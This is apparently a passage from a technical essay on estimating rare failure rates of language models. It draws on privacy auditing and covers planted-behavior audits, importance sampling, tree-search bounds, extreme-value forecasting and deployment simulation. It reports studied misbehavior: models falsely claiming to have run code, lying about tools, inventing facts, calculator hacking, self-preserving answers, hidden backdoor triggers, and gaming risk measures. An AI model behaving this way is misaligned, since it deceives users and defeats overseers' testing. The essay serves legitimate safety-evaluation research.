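Other researchers had found, through a large search over prompts, that a Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. In a test on this model, training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% as much of this behavior as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors the search had not found. A second test also distinguished a Gemma model that expresses distress after several rounds of conversation from two models that don't.

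These results are encouraging, but two behaviors are too few to estimate a detection rate. Natural test cases also leave out any behavior that every audit has missed, because someone has to discover a behavior before anyone can use it as a test.

Planted behaviors are also usually frequent. Kane and colleagues used only models that showed their behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. If a failure occurs in one conversation in a million, an audit of 2,100 conversations has about a 0.2% chance of including it, unless the audit's prompts target that failure. Detecting a behavior that appears readily in the right context is therefore weak evidence that an audit would detect one that is rare in every context.

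### Why a detected canary means something different

A privacy auditor who detects canaries more often than ε allows has found a violation. Detecting a planted behavior, by contrast, shows only that the audit can detect that behavior. It reveals no fault in the model under test, because the auditors planted the behavior themselves, usually in a different model.

A privacy auditor can use whichever canary is easiest to detect, even if it doesn't resemble real data. But a tester who plants the most detectable behavior in an AI model learns almost nothing about how well the audit would detect real failures, because that estimate depends on how closely the planted behavior resembles them.

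When a privacy audit misses canaries, its lower bound on ε is still true but less informative. In a safety test, however, missed failures can make the upper limit on the failure rate false if the tester doesn't correct for them.

Random assignment also lets the privacy auditor know how often the test would detect something when there is nothing to find. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a news publisher who adds a random nine-digit number to an article. The publisher later ranks all one billion possible numbers by how well a model predicts them. If the model never trained on the article, the actual number has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking first, however the developer built the model.

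Without the random number, the publisher would need to know how the model would have behaved if it hadn't trained on the article. Testing the model on other articles doesn't show this. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all possible models would predict well without having seen it, while no model predicts any other unseen text well. An accuser who estimates the false positive rate from the other texts gets zero, but the true rate for this text is 50%.

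Graders have no counterpart to the billion equally likely numbers. A tester can choose at random whether to give a grader a known bad output or a harmless one, and measure how well the grader tells them apart. But someone first has to judge which outputs are bad, and the test can't show whether real failures look like the planted ones.

Even when a behavior has been planted, it can be uncertain whether the model has it. A privacy auditor knows which canaries went into the training data, but training a model on examples of a behavior doesn't guarantee that it learns the behavior. When Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, only seven clearly showed the behavior they were supposed to have. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, it is unclear whether the audit missed the behavior or the model never learned it.

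Sensitivity can also change from one model to the next, so testers have to measure it again for each new model. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deceptive behavior often depends on reading the model's written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming less informative, partly because newer models can solve harder problems without writing it down.

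## Can a deliberate search for failures prove that a claimed rate is too low?

A safety tester can try to refute a claimed failure rate the way a privacy auditor refutes a claimed ε, by searching for failures and deriving a lower bound. The tester also has to work out how probable each failure is under the stated conditions. The simplest search sends a model the same request repeatedly.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

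In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. The requests were plain questions without jailbreaks, such as how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. For each request, they recorded the model's greedy answer, which always uses the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers with ordinary randomness. A small judge model decided which answers were harmful.

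| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Results like these can refute a claim. Suppose someone had claimed that Olmo-3-7B answers each of these requests harmfully at most once in a million attempts. Each request would then have at most a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. We would therefore expect at most about three of the 313 requests to produce one, but 56 did in the experiment.

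The evidence about any single request is weaker. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a lower limit of about five in a million, with 95% confidence. A tester who picks that request from among 313 because it failed has to apply the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the limit to about 16 in a billion.

The judge's false alarms also matter more than in an ordinary benchmark, because each request has 10,000 chances to trigger one. If the judge wrongly flagged two in every 100,000 harmless answers, about 18% of requests would produce at least one flag, the same share as for Olmo-3-7B. So a tester has to check that the flagged answers really are harmful before using them to refute a claim.

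### Sampling from an altered model

Repeated sampling is wasteful because most of the answers it draws are harmless. Importance sampling reduces this waste by drawing answers from a different model, called the proposal, and correcting for the difference between the two models. Angell and colleagues make their proposal by altering the original model to give harmful answers more often.

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to the request, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. After drawing k answers from the altered model, the tester estimates the original model's failure rate as

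(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

The weight of an answer is the ratio p/q. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it half the time. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Among 1,000 answers from the altered model, about 500 are harmful, and the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. A tester who drew 1,000 answers from the original model would have a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

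Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They needed 500 answers to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They could check this only for requests where 10,000 plain samples contained at least one harmful answer. Some of their estimates are far lower, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request, and plain sampling can't confirm figures that small. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

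Yang and colleagues trained their altered models specifically for this purpose and estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs.

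Each event in that comparison was the appearance of a certain token anywhere in the output, which has no particular safety meaning. Yang and colleagues chose such events because the model assigns a probability to every token at every step, so they could calculate accurate reference values without waiting for the token to appear. They could not do the same for harmful behavior judged by another model.

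### Failures that the altered model misses

Suppose the original model also gives a second, differently worded harmful answer nine times in 10,000, which brings its true failure rate to 0.1%. The altered model gives this answer only once in 100,000 attempts, so the answer's weight is 0.0009 / 0.00001 = 90.

In 99 out of 100 experiments with 1,000 samples, the second answer never appears, and the estimate is about 0.01%, ten times too low. In the remaining experiment it appears, usually once, and adds 90 / 1,000, or nine percentage points, so the estimate is about 90 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, because its average over many experiments is exactly right, but in nearly every experiment it is far too low.

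The tester can't see this in the data. In the typical experiment, all of the roughly 500 harmful answers have the same weight, which looks ideal. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, measures how evenly the observed weights are spread and can stay high while the samples miss failures that account for most of the true rate. Training an altered model to fail more often makes the problem worse if the model learns to repeat a few easily found failures.

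Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) measured such underestimates in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, using a small model that writes children's stories. They used two existing methods, including the one by Angell and colleagues, to estimate how often the model's continuation of an opening line is highly toxic. The methods gave 4.5 and 4.7 per 100,000, close to the reference rate of 4.4 from a much larger plain sample. They then lowered the toxicity threshold, so that more stories counted, and reused the same samples. The reference rate rose to 28.9 per 100,000, but the estimates rose only to 12.1 and 11.3, because the altered sampling had concentrated on the most toxic stories.

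In a test of Llama-3.1-8B on requests about illegal goods, one of these methods, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, estimated a failure rate of zero in all five runs, although plain sampling put the rate at 0.25%. Each run used 1,024 samples. That many plain samples would have had about a 92% chance of including at least one failure, so the guided search did worse here than plain sampling.

Liu and colleagues propose sampling only from the original model. They pause generation at intervals and group the partial answers by how likely they seem to lead to a failure. They copy answers in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights to keep each group's total weight the same. The estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, and the samples can be reused if the definition of failure changes. With the lower toxicity threshold, the versions guided partly by the model's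 internal activity came within about 2% of the reference rate.

Their results also show that an unbiased estimator can still give a poor estimate in a single run. When they grouped the partial answers at random, 91% of runs returned an estimate of zero, yet the average over all runs was above the reference rate.

### A valid bound from an unreliable estimate

An estimate that is usually too low can still refute a claim. The argument uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average. Let X be the estimate and p the true failure rate. If X averages p and is never negative, it can't reach 20p more than 5% of the time, because those cases alone would push the average above p:

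Pr[X ≥ 20p] ≤ p / 20p = 0.05.

Therefore, p is greater than X/20 in at least 95% of experiments, so dividing the estimate X by 20 gives a lower bound on p with 95% confidence, whatever the weights are.

In the example with two harmful answers, the typical estimate of 0.01% gives a lower bound of 0.0005%. The true rate is 0.1%, so the bound is correct but weak. The occasional estimate of 9% gives a bound of 0.45%, which is false because it exceeds the true rate, but this happens in only 1% of experiments, within the permitted 5%.

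A tester can recover much of the factor of 20 by splitting the samples into independent batches, with the number of batches fixed in advance. By Markov's inequality, the chance that one batch's estimate is at least c times the true rate is at most 1/c. With ten batches, the chance that every estimate is that high is at most 1/c¹⁰, which is 5% at c = 1.35. Dividing the smallest of the ten estimates by 1.35 therefore also gives a valid 95% lower bound. In the example, with 100 answers per batch, the smallest estimate would typically be around 84 in a million and the bound about 62 in a million. That is high enough to refute a claimed rate of one in 100,000, which the earlier bound of five in a million could not do.

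These bounds remain valid even if the altered model can't produce some failures. The estimate is then too low on average, which makes it even less likely to exceed 20p. Poor coverage only weakens the lower bound, as a weak attack does in a privacy audit.

As in a privacy audit, the tester has to finish designing the altered model before drawing the samples for the bound. A tester who tries ten altered models and reports the best result has to divide it by 200 instead of 20. The tester also has to check for false alarms, because a single harmless answer with a large weight can produce a high estimate if the grader flags it.

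### Adding up exact probabilities

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* presents a lower bound that doesn't depend on chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, so its possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The probability of a partial answer is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. A search program explores part of the tree, runs the grader on each partial answer, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

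Suppose a model begins its answer with a certain word with probability 0.001 and then continues with a harmful phrase with probability 0.2. This branch has probability 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. Suppose the search also finds another harmful branch with probability 0.00005. The two branches can't both occur in the same answer, so their probabilities add, and the model's failure rate on this prompt must be at least 0.00025, or 0.025%. If the grader is right about both branches, this bound is certain and needs no confidence level.

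The search favors branches that are probable and whose internal activity resembles that of harmful answers. If this guidance is poor, the program finds fewer harmful answers and the bound is lower but still valid. More searching can never lower the bound, whereas a limit from random sampling can fall as more harmless samples come in.

The method requires that once a partial answer counts as harmful, every continuation of it does too. A list of forbidden words meets this condition. A judge that reads the whole answer may not meet it, because a model can begin to comply and then retract what it said. With such a judge, the program could count only finished answers.

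The experiments compared this method with plain sampling on seven combinations of model and prompt, with 1,000 generated tokens for each method and setting. That is very few tokens for plain sampling. Judging by the width of its confidence intervals, it produced between about 11 and 95 answers in the settings where it found no failures. The table gives the results at temperature 1.0 when the model chose among its ten most probable tokens at each step.

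| Model | Subject of the request | Lower limit from plain sampling (95% interval) | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Dangerous substance | 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Dangerous substance | 0 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Breaking into Wi-Fi | 0 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bank robbery | 0 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dangerous substance | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bank robbery | 0.024 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
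| Llama 3.1 8B | Breaking into Wi-Fi | 0.006 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The highest tree bound at any setting was 1.3 in a million, for the bank robbery request to Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 0.4. At low temperatures, many bounds were much smaller, and for Phi-4 at a temperature of 0.2 the search found nothing.

Whether such a bound matters depends on its size. If people sent the dangerous-substance request to Llama 3.2 3B a billion times a day, a lower bound of 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ would mean at least 430 failures a day, and it refutes a claimed rate of one in ten million. For Phi-4, the bound means at least one failure in about 120 years at the same volume. This refutes a claim that failure is impossible, but hardly any numerical rate that a developer would claim.

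In the last two rows, where failures are common, the tree bound misses nearly all of the true rate. A common failure usually consists of an enormous number of differently worded answers, each with a tiny probability, and the search has to find them one by one. For example, if a model gives every token in a 128-token answer a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰. Plain sampling doesn't need to list these answers. A tester can run both methods and use the higher bound, which then holds with the confidence of the sampling method.

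The certainty also applies only to what the grader measures. Most of these experiments used short word lists as graders. One list, for bank robbery, included "gun" and "fire", so a refusal that mentioned guns would count as harmful.

### Searching over prompts

A claimed failure rate often covers a whole distribution of requests, so the tester has to search for inputs as well. Wu and Hilton studied this problem in 2024 by estimating how often a random input makes a particular token the top choice of very small language models, with one, two and four layers. They ran more than four billion random inputs to establish the true rates, and selected tokens whose rates were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

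Importance sampling, this time with an altered distribution of inputs, did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling if the tester can calculate how much more likely it makes each input than the stated distribution does. The tester can then use these ratios and the failures found to estimate how often failures occur under the stated distribution.

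Importance sampling still depends on finding examples. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Parulekar and Liu (2026) encountered a milder version of this problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, where searching over inputs often found nothing for the rarest tokens and the estimate fell to zero.

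One of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods avoids estimates of zero but tends to overestimate rare events. Parulekar and Liu consider this useful when missing a real danger would be worse than a false alarm. But the method can't refute a claimed rate, because an estimate above the claim might just be an overestimate.

Eshra and colleagues developed a search that needs only prompts and responses, so it works through a commercial interface. They measured how often models produce extremely long outputs, which are costly to run. Their method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% with the longest outputs. It then randomly changes these prompts, accepting only changes that keep the output above the cutoff for that 10%, until it has 1,000 prompts again. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

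For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the required length rose over three rounds from 878 to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final 1,000 prompts led to outputs of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and plain sampling with the same number would have found only one or two cases. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, the estimate was 1.3%, which is high enough to measure by plain sampling.

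These estimates have no guaranteed lower bound. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties, such as several prompts with equally long outputs, can bias the result, so the argument from Markov's inequality doesn't strictly apply. Their estimates agreed with direct sampling in all four comparisons they ran, and they make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

The rates also depend heavily on which language model helps generate the prompts. The estimated rate of repetitive output from Qwen3.8-27B was 5.0% with one prompt generator and 0.09% with another.

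This kind of search relies on a behavior that comes in degrees, such as length. Yang and colleagues note that many dangerous actions don't come in degrees. For example, an agent either deletes an important database or it doesn't, and a harmless run doesn't show how close it came. They suggest guiding the search with a related measure, such as the probability that the agent issues a delete command, while counting only actual deletions as failures. The measure has to cover all the important routes to the failure, since the search may miss any it leaves out.

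### Which claims a search can refute

A lower bound for a single prompt refutes claims about that prompt, and a small change in wording can greatly change the rate of harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 of their requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat any safeguards. Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the rewording with the highest rate.

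A claim about every possible request is therefore much easier to refute. If a developer promises that no request will produce a harmful answer more than once in a million attempts, the tester can choose the worst wording they can find, as a privacy auditor can choose the worst canary. A single request refutes the promise if the lower bound on its rate of harmful answers is above the promised rate. The tester must compute that bound from answers sampled after choosing the request.

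To refute a claim about average use, the tester also needs to know how common the requests that cause failures are. If certain requests make up a share w of all use and each fails at a rate of at least L, the overall failure rate is at least w × L. If we take Phi-4's 19% as exact, that one wording would refute a claimed overall rate of one in a billion only if it made up more than one in 190 million requests. A developer can look up this share in usage records, but an outside tester usually can't. Failure rates on requests that nobody has tested have to be forecast.

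A search that finds few failures doesn't show that the failure rate is low. If 1,000 answers from the original model are all harmless, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate for that request. Harmless answers from an altered model give no such limit, because the original model may fail with answers that the altered one hardly ever gives. The tree search could in principle give an upper limit by adding up the probabilities of the harmless finished answers and subtracting the total from 100%, but it explores so little of the tree that the result would usually be close to 100%. A tester who wants an upper limit as well as a lower bound has to set aside part of the budget for ordinary samples from the original model.

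## Can rates too small to observe be forecast from more common events?

Privacy auditors already draw conclusions about events they never see. Whether a guarantee holds can depend on outcomes about as rare as δ, often one in 100,000, and observing enough of them would take millions of trials. Because DP-SGD's noise is Gaussian, Nasr and colleagues can avoid this by estimating the position and width of the bell curve from ordinary outcomes, then calculating how often extreme ones occur.

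Suppose an attacker's scores follow one Gaussian curve when the canary is absent and another of the same width when it is present. At one threshold, the attacker has a false positive rate of 23% and a true positive rate of 31%. The usual conversion gives ε ≥ ln(0.31/0.23) ≈ 0.3, and more trials at this threshold would not raise it. But under the Gaussian assumption, these two rates also determine the distance between the curves, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation. At δ = 10⁻⁵, that distance implies an ε of about 1. To observe an ε of 1 directly, the attacker would need a threshold so strict that false positives occurred only a few times in 100,000.

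In one comparison, the usual conversion needed 100 million observations to come close to the proven ε, while the Gaussian conversion needed 1,000. The auditors also take a measurement at every training step, with and without the canary, so two training runs are enough for the audit.

This works only if the code adds the noise the auditor assumes. Suppose a bug skips the noise at one step in a million. A training run of 2,500 steps then has a 0.25% chance of exposing the canary completely, which is 250 times a δ of 10⁻⁵. An audit of two runs would almost certainly miss the bug, and the fitted curves would look normal. Nasr and colleagues expect their own audit to miss some errors, such as a biased selection of training batches.

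### The forecasting method

A language model's failures may follow a known curve even though nobody designed them to. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a pattern in elicitation probabilities, which show how close a query comes to failure even if it has produced only harmless answers so far.

The tester draws queries at random from the distribution expected in use, measures the elicitation probability p of each, and converts it to a score:

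ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. In a sample of 1,000 queries, the highest score is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is the level that one in 100 reaches. Let ψ(n) be the level that one query in n reaches. The tester fits a straight line to the ten highest scores,

ln(1/n) = a · ψ(n) + b,

and extends it to the number of queries expected in deployment. The formula p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) converts the forecast score back into a probability.

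For example, suppose the top one-in-100 query has p = 0.0001 and the top one-in-1,000 query has p = 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times as large. If the score follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by 0.75 again. The top one-in-100,000 query is two tenfold increases further on, so its −ln p is 6.91 × 0.75² ≈ 3.89, and p is about 0.02.

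| Query | −ln p | Score ψ | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 10 million | 2.19 | −0.78 | 0.11 | Forecast |

A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably find no failures, yet the model is forecast to fail fairly often on some queries in a large deployment.

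The same line gives the share of queries whose p exceeds a given threshold. In the example, about one query in 100 billion would fail at least half the time. To forecast the chance of at least one failure among n answers, Jones and colleagues combine the measured probabilities for ordinary queries with the forecast probabilities for the riskiest. This chance can be high even when no single query is very risky.

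Jones and colleagues expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many random values approaches one of three types. One type, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this kind of plot. To explain why elicitation scores should be of the Gumbel type, they offer an analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of the computation spent rises. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimization, so its result might improve in the same way, which makes a straight line plausible but not proven.

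### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each of four other models would respond with a particular sentence containing harmful information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. This is equivalent to assuming that −ln p has a log-normal distribution.

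| | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the worst query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Average error for the share of queries above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Average error for the chance of at least one failure | 19-fold | 330-fold |

(The averages are taken on a logarithmic scale. The third row concerns the probability of a keyword instead of the whole sentence.)

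The straight-line forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was much larger than tenfold, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The probability of one fixed sentence is quick to compute, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. Many, but not all, of the plots were close to straight. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the riskiest query would fail more than half the time.

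They also tested whether some system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no system prompt in the evaluation sample had made such an answer the more likely choice, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline, so the line's advantage was much smaller here.

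The choice of what to measure also matters in automated driving, where researchers have used extreme value theory to predict collisions from measures of how dangerous ordinary traffic situations are. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the accuracy of these predictions depends heavily on which measure they use. For language models, better estimates of each query's risk could replace the fixed sentences. Angell and colleagues propose their importance sampling estimates for this purpose, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests using its own estimates in the same way.

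Angell and colleagues also made predictions of their own without fitting a line. They took 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, estimated the risk of a random 30%, and used the observed distribution to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were reliable, but the task was much easier because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and almost every request had rewordings in both. An observed distribution gives no probability to risks higher than any in the sample, so this approach can't replace extrapolation when the deployment is a million times larger than the sample.

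Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sample. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion requires extending the line by another factor of 1,000, where nobody has checked it. This is a general problem with the method. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of the field, calls evaluating extrapolations "extremely difficult in practice" and recommends relying mainly on theoretical analysis to establish when a method works.

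### Failures that leave no trace in ordinary queries

In a privacy audit, the Gaussian shape comes from the code that adds the noise. For model behavior, the straight line is a pattern that researchers have observed in some data, and other patterns that seem just as natural have failed. Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often a small language model would output a given token by fitting a bell curve to the gap between that token's score and the highest score, then calculating how often the gap would close. Their estimates were barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

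Even a line that fits all the available data perfectly can miss a separate kind of failure. For example, two models might behave identically on ordinary inputs, but the second also has a trigger that occurs in one input in 10 million and always causes a failure. At a billion queries a day, the trigger would cause about 100 daily failures.

A sample of 1,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of including the trigger, and even a million queries have only about a 10% chance. If the sample misses the trigger, the tester gets the same data from both models and must make the same forecast for both, so it will be wrong for at least one of them. A more sophisticated curve doesn't help, because the data contain no information about the trigger. The tester could allow for a trigger only by giving the same warning about every model, including the safe ones.

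The rule of three still applies to both models, so a thousand clean tests put an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate of each. A forecast gives a much lower figure from the same number of tests, but only by assuming that the worst failures are extreme versions of the milder ones in the sample. Privacy auditors face the same difficulty with the All or Nothing algorithm, because its ordinary outputs contain no sign of the rare run that exposes everything.

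Someone could also create such a trigger deliberately. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant triggers that no feasible amount of querying would reveal.

Eshra and colleagues avoid extrapolation by searching in stages and observing some cases at every stage. But their search would probably miss the trigger too, unless prompts close to it already produced somewhat worse behavior.

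### Later tests

Natural failures may also come in separate kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the straight-line method on 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured risk as the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random samples.

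For every model, the typical forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the size where it did worst, the true risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. However, each forecast used only 44 prompts, less than half the number in Jones and colleagues' smallest samples, and the test covered only one behavior.

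Schwarzer and Niekum also found that the forecasts go wrong partly because of how the method places the highest scores. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that about one query in 1,000 reaches, but the true rate, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is closer to one in 1,800. The fitted line is therefore usually too steep, which makes forecasts too high. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts were more often too high than too low.

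The forecast is too high if the scores level off beyond the sample, and too low if they start to rise faster. Even the tail of a normal distribution, whose maxima do approach the Gumbel type, curves gradually on this plot. The forecast is also too low when the sample lacks a rare, risky kind of input, as in the trigger example.

Such forecasts can be too low or too high depending on the sample size. In another experiment with WildChat prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum used the log-probability of an offensive first word as the score and forecast its highest value in sets ten times as large as the sample. On average, the forecasts were too low with samples of 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000. With samples of 5,000, they were also too high on average for three of four other scores, including the length of the response.

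A tester therefore can't treat the usual overestimate as a safety margin or remove it with a fixed correction. The method of Jones and colleagues also gives no confidence bound, so even an accurate forecast lacks the stated confidence level of a Clopper-Pearson limit. If the forecast is high, the tester has good reason to search for the failure before release, and finding it can refute a claimed rate. A low forecast supports a claim only as far as the tester can defend the assumption about the tail.

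### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small sample and a simulated deployment, and forecast the deployment's highest risks from the sample. They then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. Making the model riskier could also make it more predictable, so their main method allows only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk.

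They tested this on a small model instructed never to reveal a password. About one prompt in 300 was a specially optimized attack, so a sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not trained on. Training the model only to keep the password secret reduced the error by a factor of less than 6.

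On the toxic prompts, the main method made the models' replies collapse, mostly into strings of asterisks. A gentler version left ordinary replies intact, reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts.

This training brings behavior slightly closer to the privacy case, because the developer shapes the tail instead of hoping that it is straight. But DP-SGD adds noise with a specified distribution regardless of the training data, whereas this training straightens the tail only for the kinds of prompts it includes. It can't remove a trigger that never appears in those prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model might learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of two versions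 of a larger model. The version without this training leaked the password in 388 replies, and the version with it leaked the password in none.

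## Do the tests resemble the conditions in which the model is used?

A failure rate measured on test queries describes the distribution those queries came from, so it may not apply if users ask for other things. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee covers every pair of neighboring datasets. A developer can retrain with the same settings on next year's data and keep the same ε, however much the data have changed.

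Suppose a model fails on 1% of questions about drug doses and on one in 100,000 other questions. If one question in 1,000 concerns drug doses, the overall failure rate is about 2 per 100,000. If hospitals adopt the model and the share of drug-dose questions rises to one in ten, the failure rate rises to about 101 per 100,000, although the model has not changed.

A tester can bound the effect of such a shift by assuming that no kind of request becomes more than c times as common as it was in the test. The failure rate then can't rise by more than a factor of c. Here the share of drug questions grew 100-fold and the failure rate about 50-fold. But no finite c exists for requests that the test distribution didn't include.

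### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer with an earlier model in use can test the next one on what people ask the current one. Williams and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, call their method deployment simulation. They pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet, and graders count the known kinds. The share of replies that the graders flag is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in these known ways after release. Once the model is released, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with it and compares the results.

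This comparison can't reveal what the graders miss. A grader that misses half of a model's lies before release will probably miss half of them afterward too, so the forecast can match the observed rate exactly even though both are too low.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. It included only conversations whose users allow this use, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the others involved deception, such as inventing facts. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, but simulating several did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

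Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first assumes that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. The second uses "challenging prompts", real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results on such prompts but warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". To turn scores on these prompts into forecasts, Williams and colleagues used earlier models to estimate how the scores relate to rates in actual use.

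### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Actual rate, previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

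The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among the kinds of forbidden content that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were ties, because no model had produced extremist content in response to the prompts. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, and a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large.

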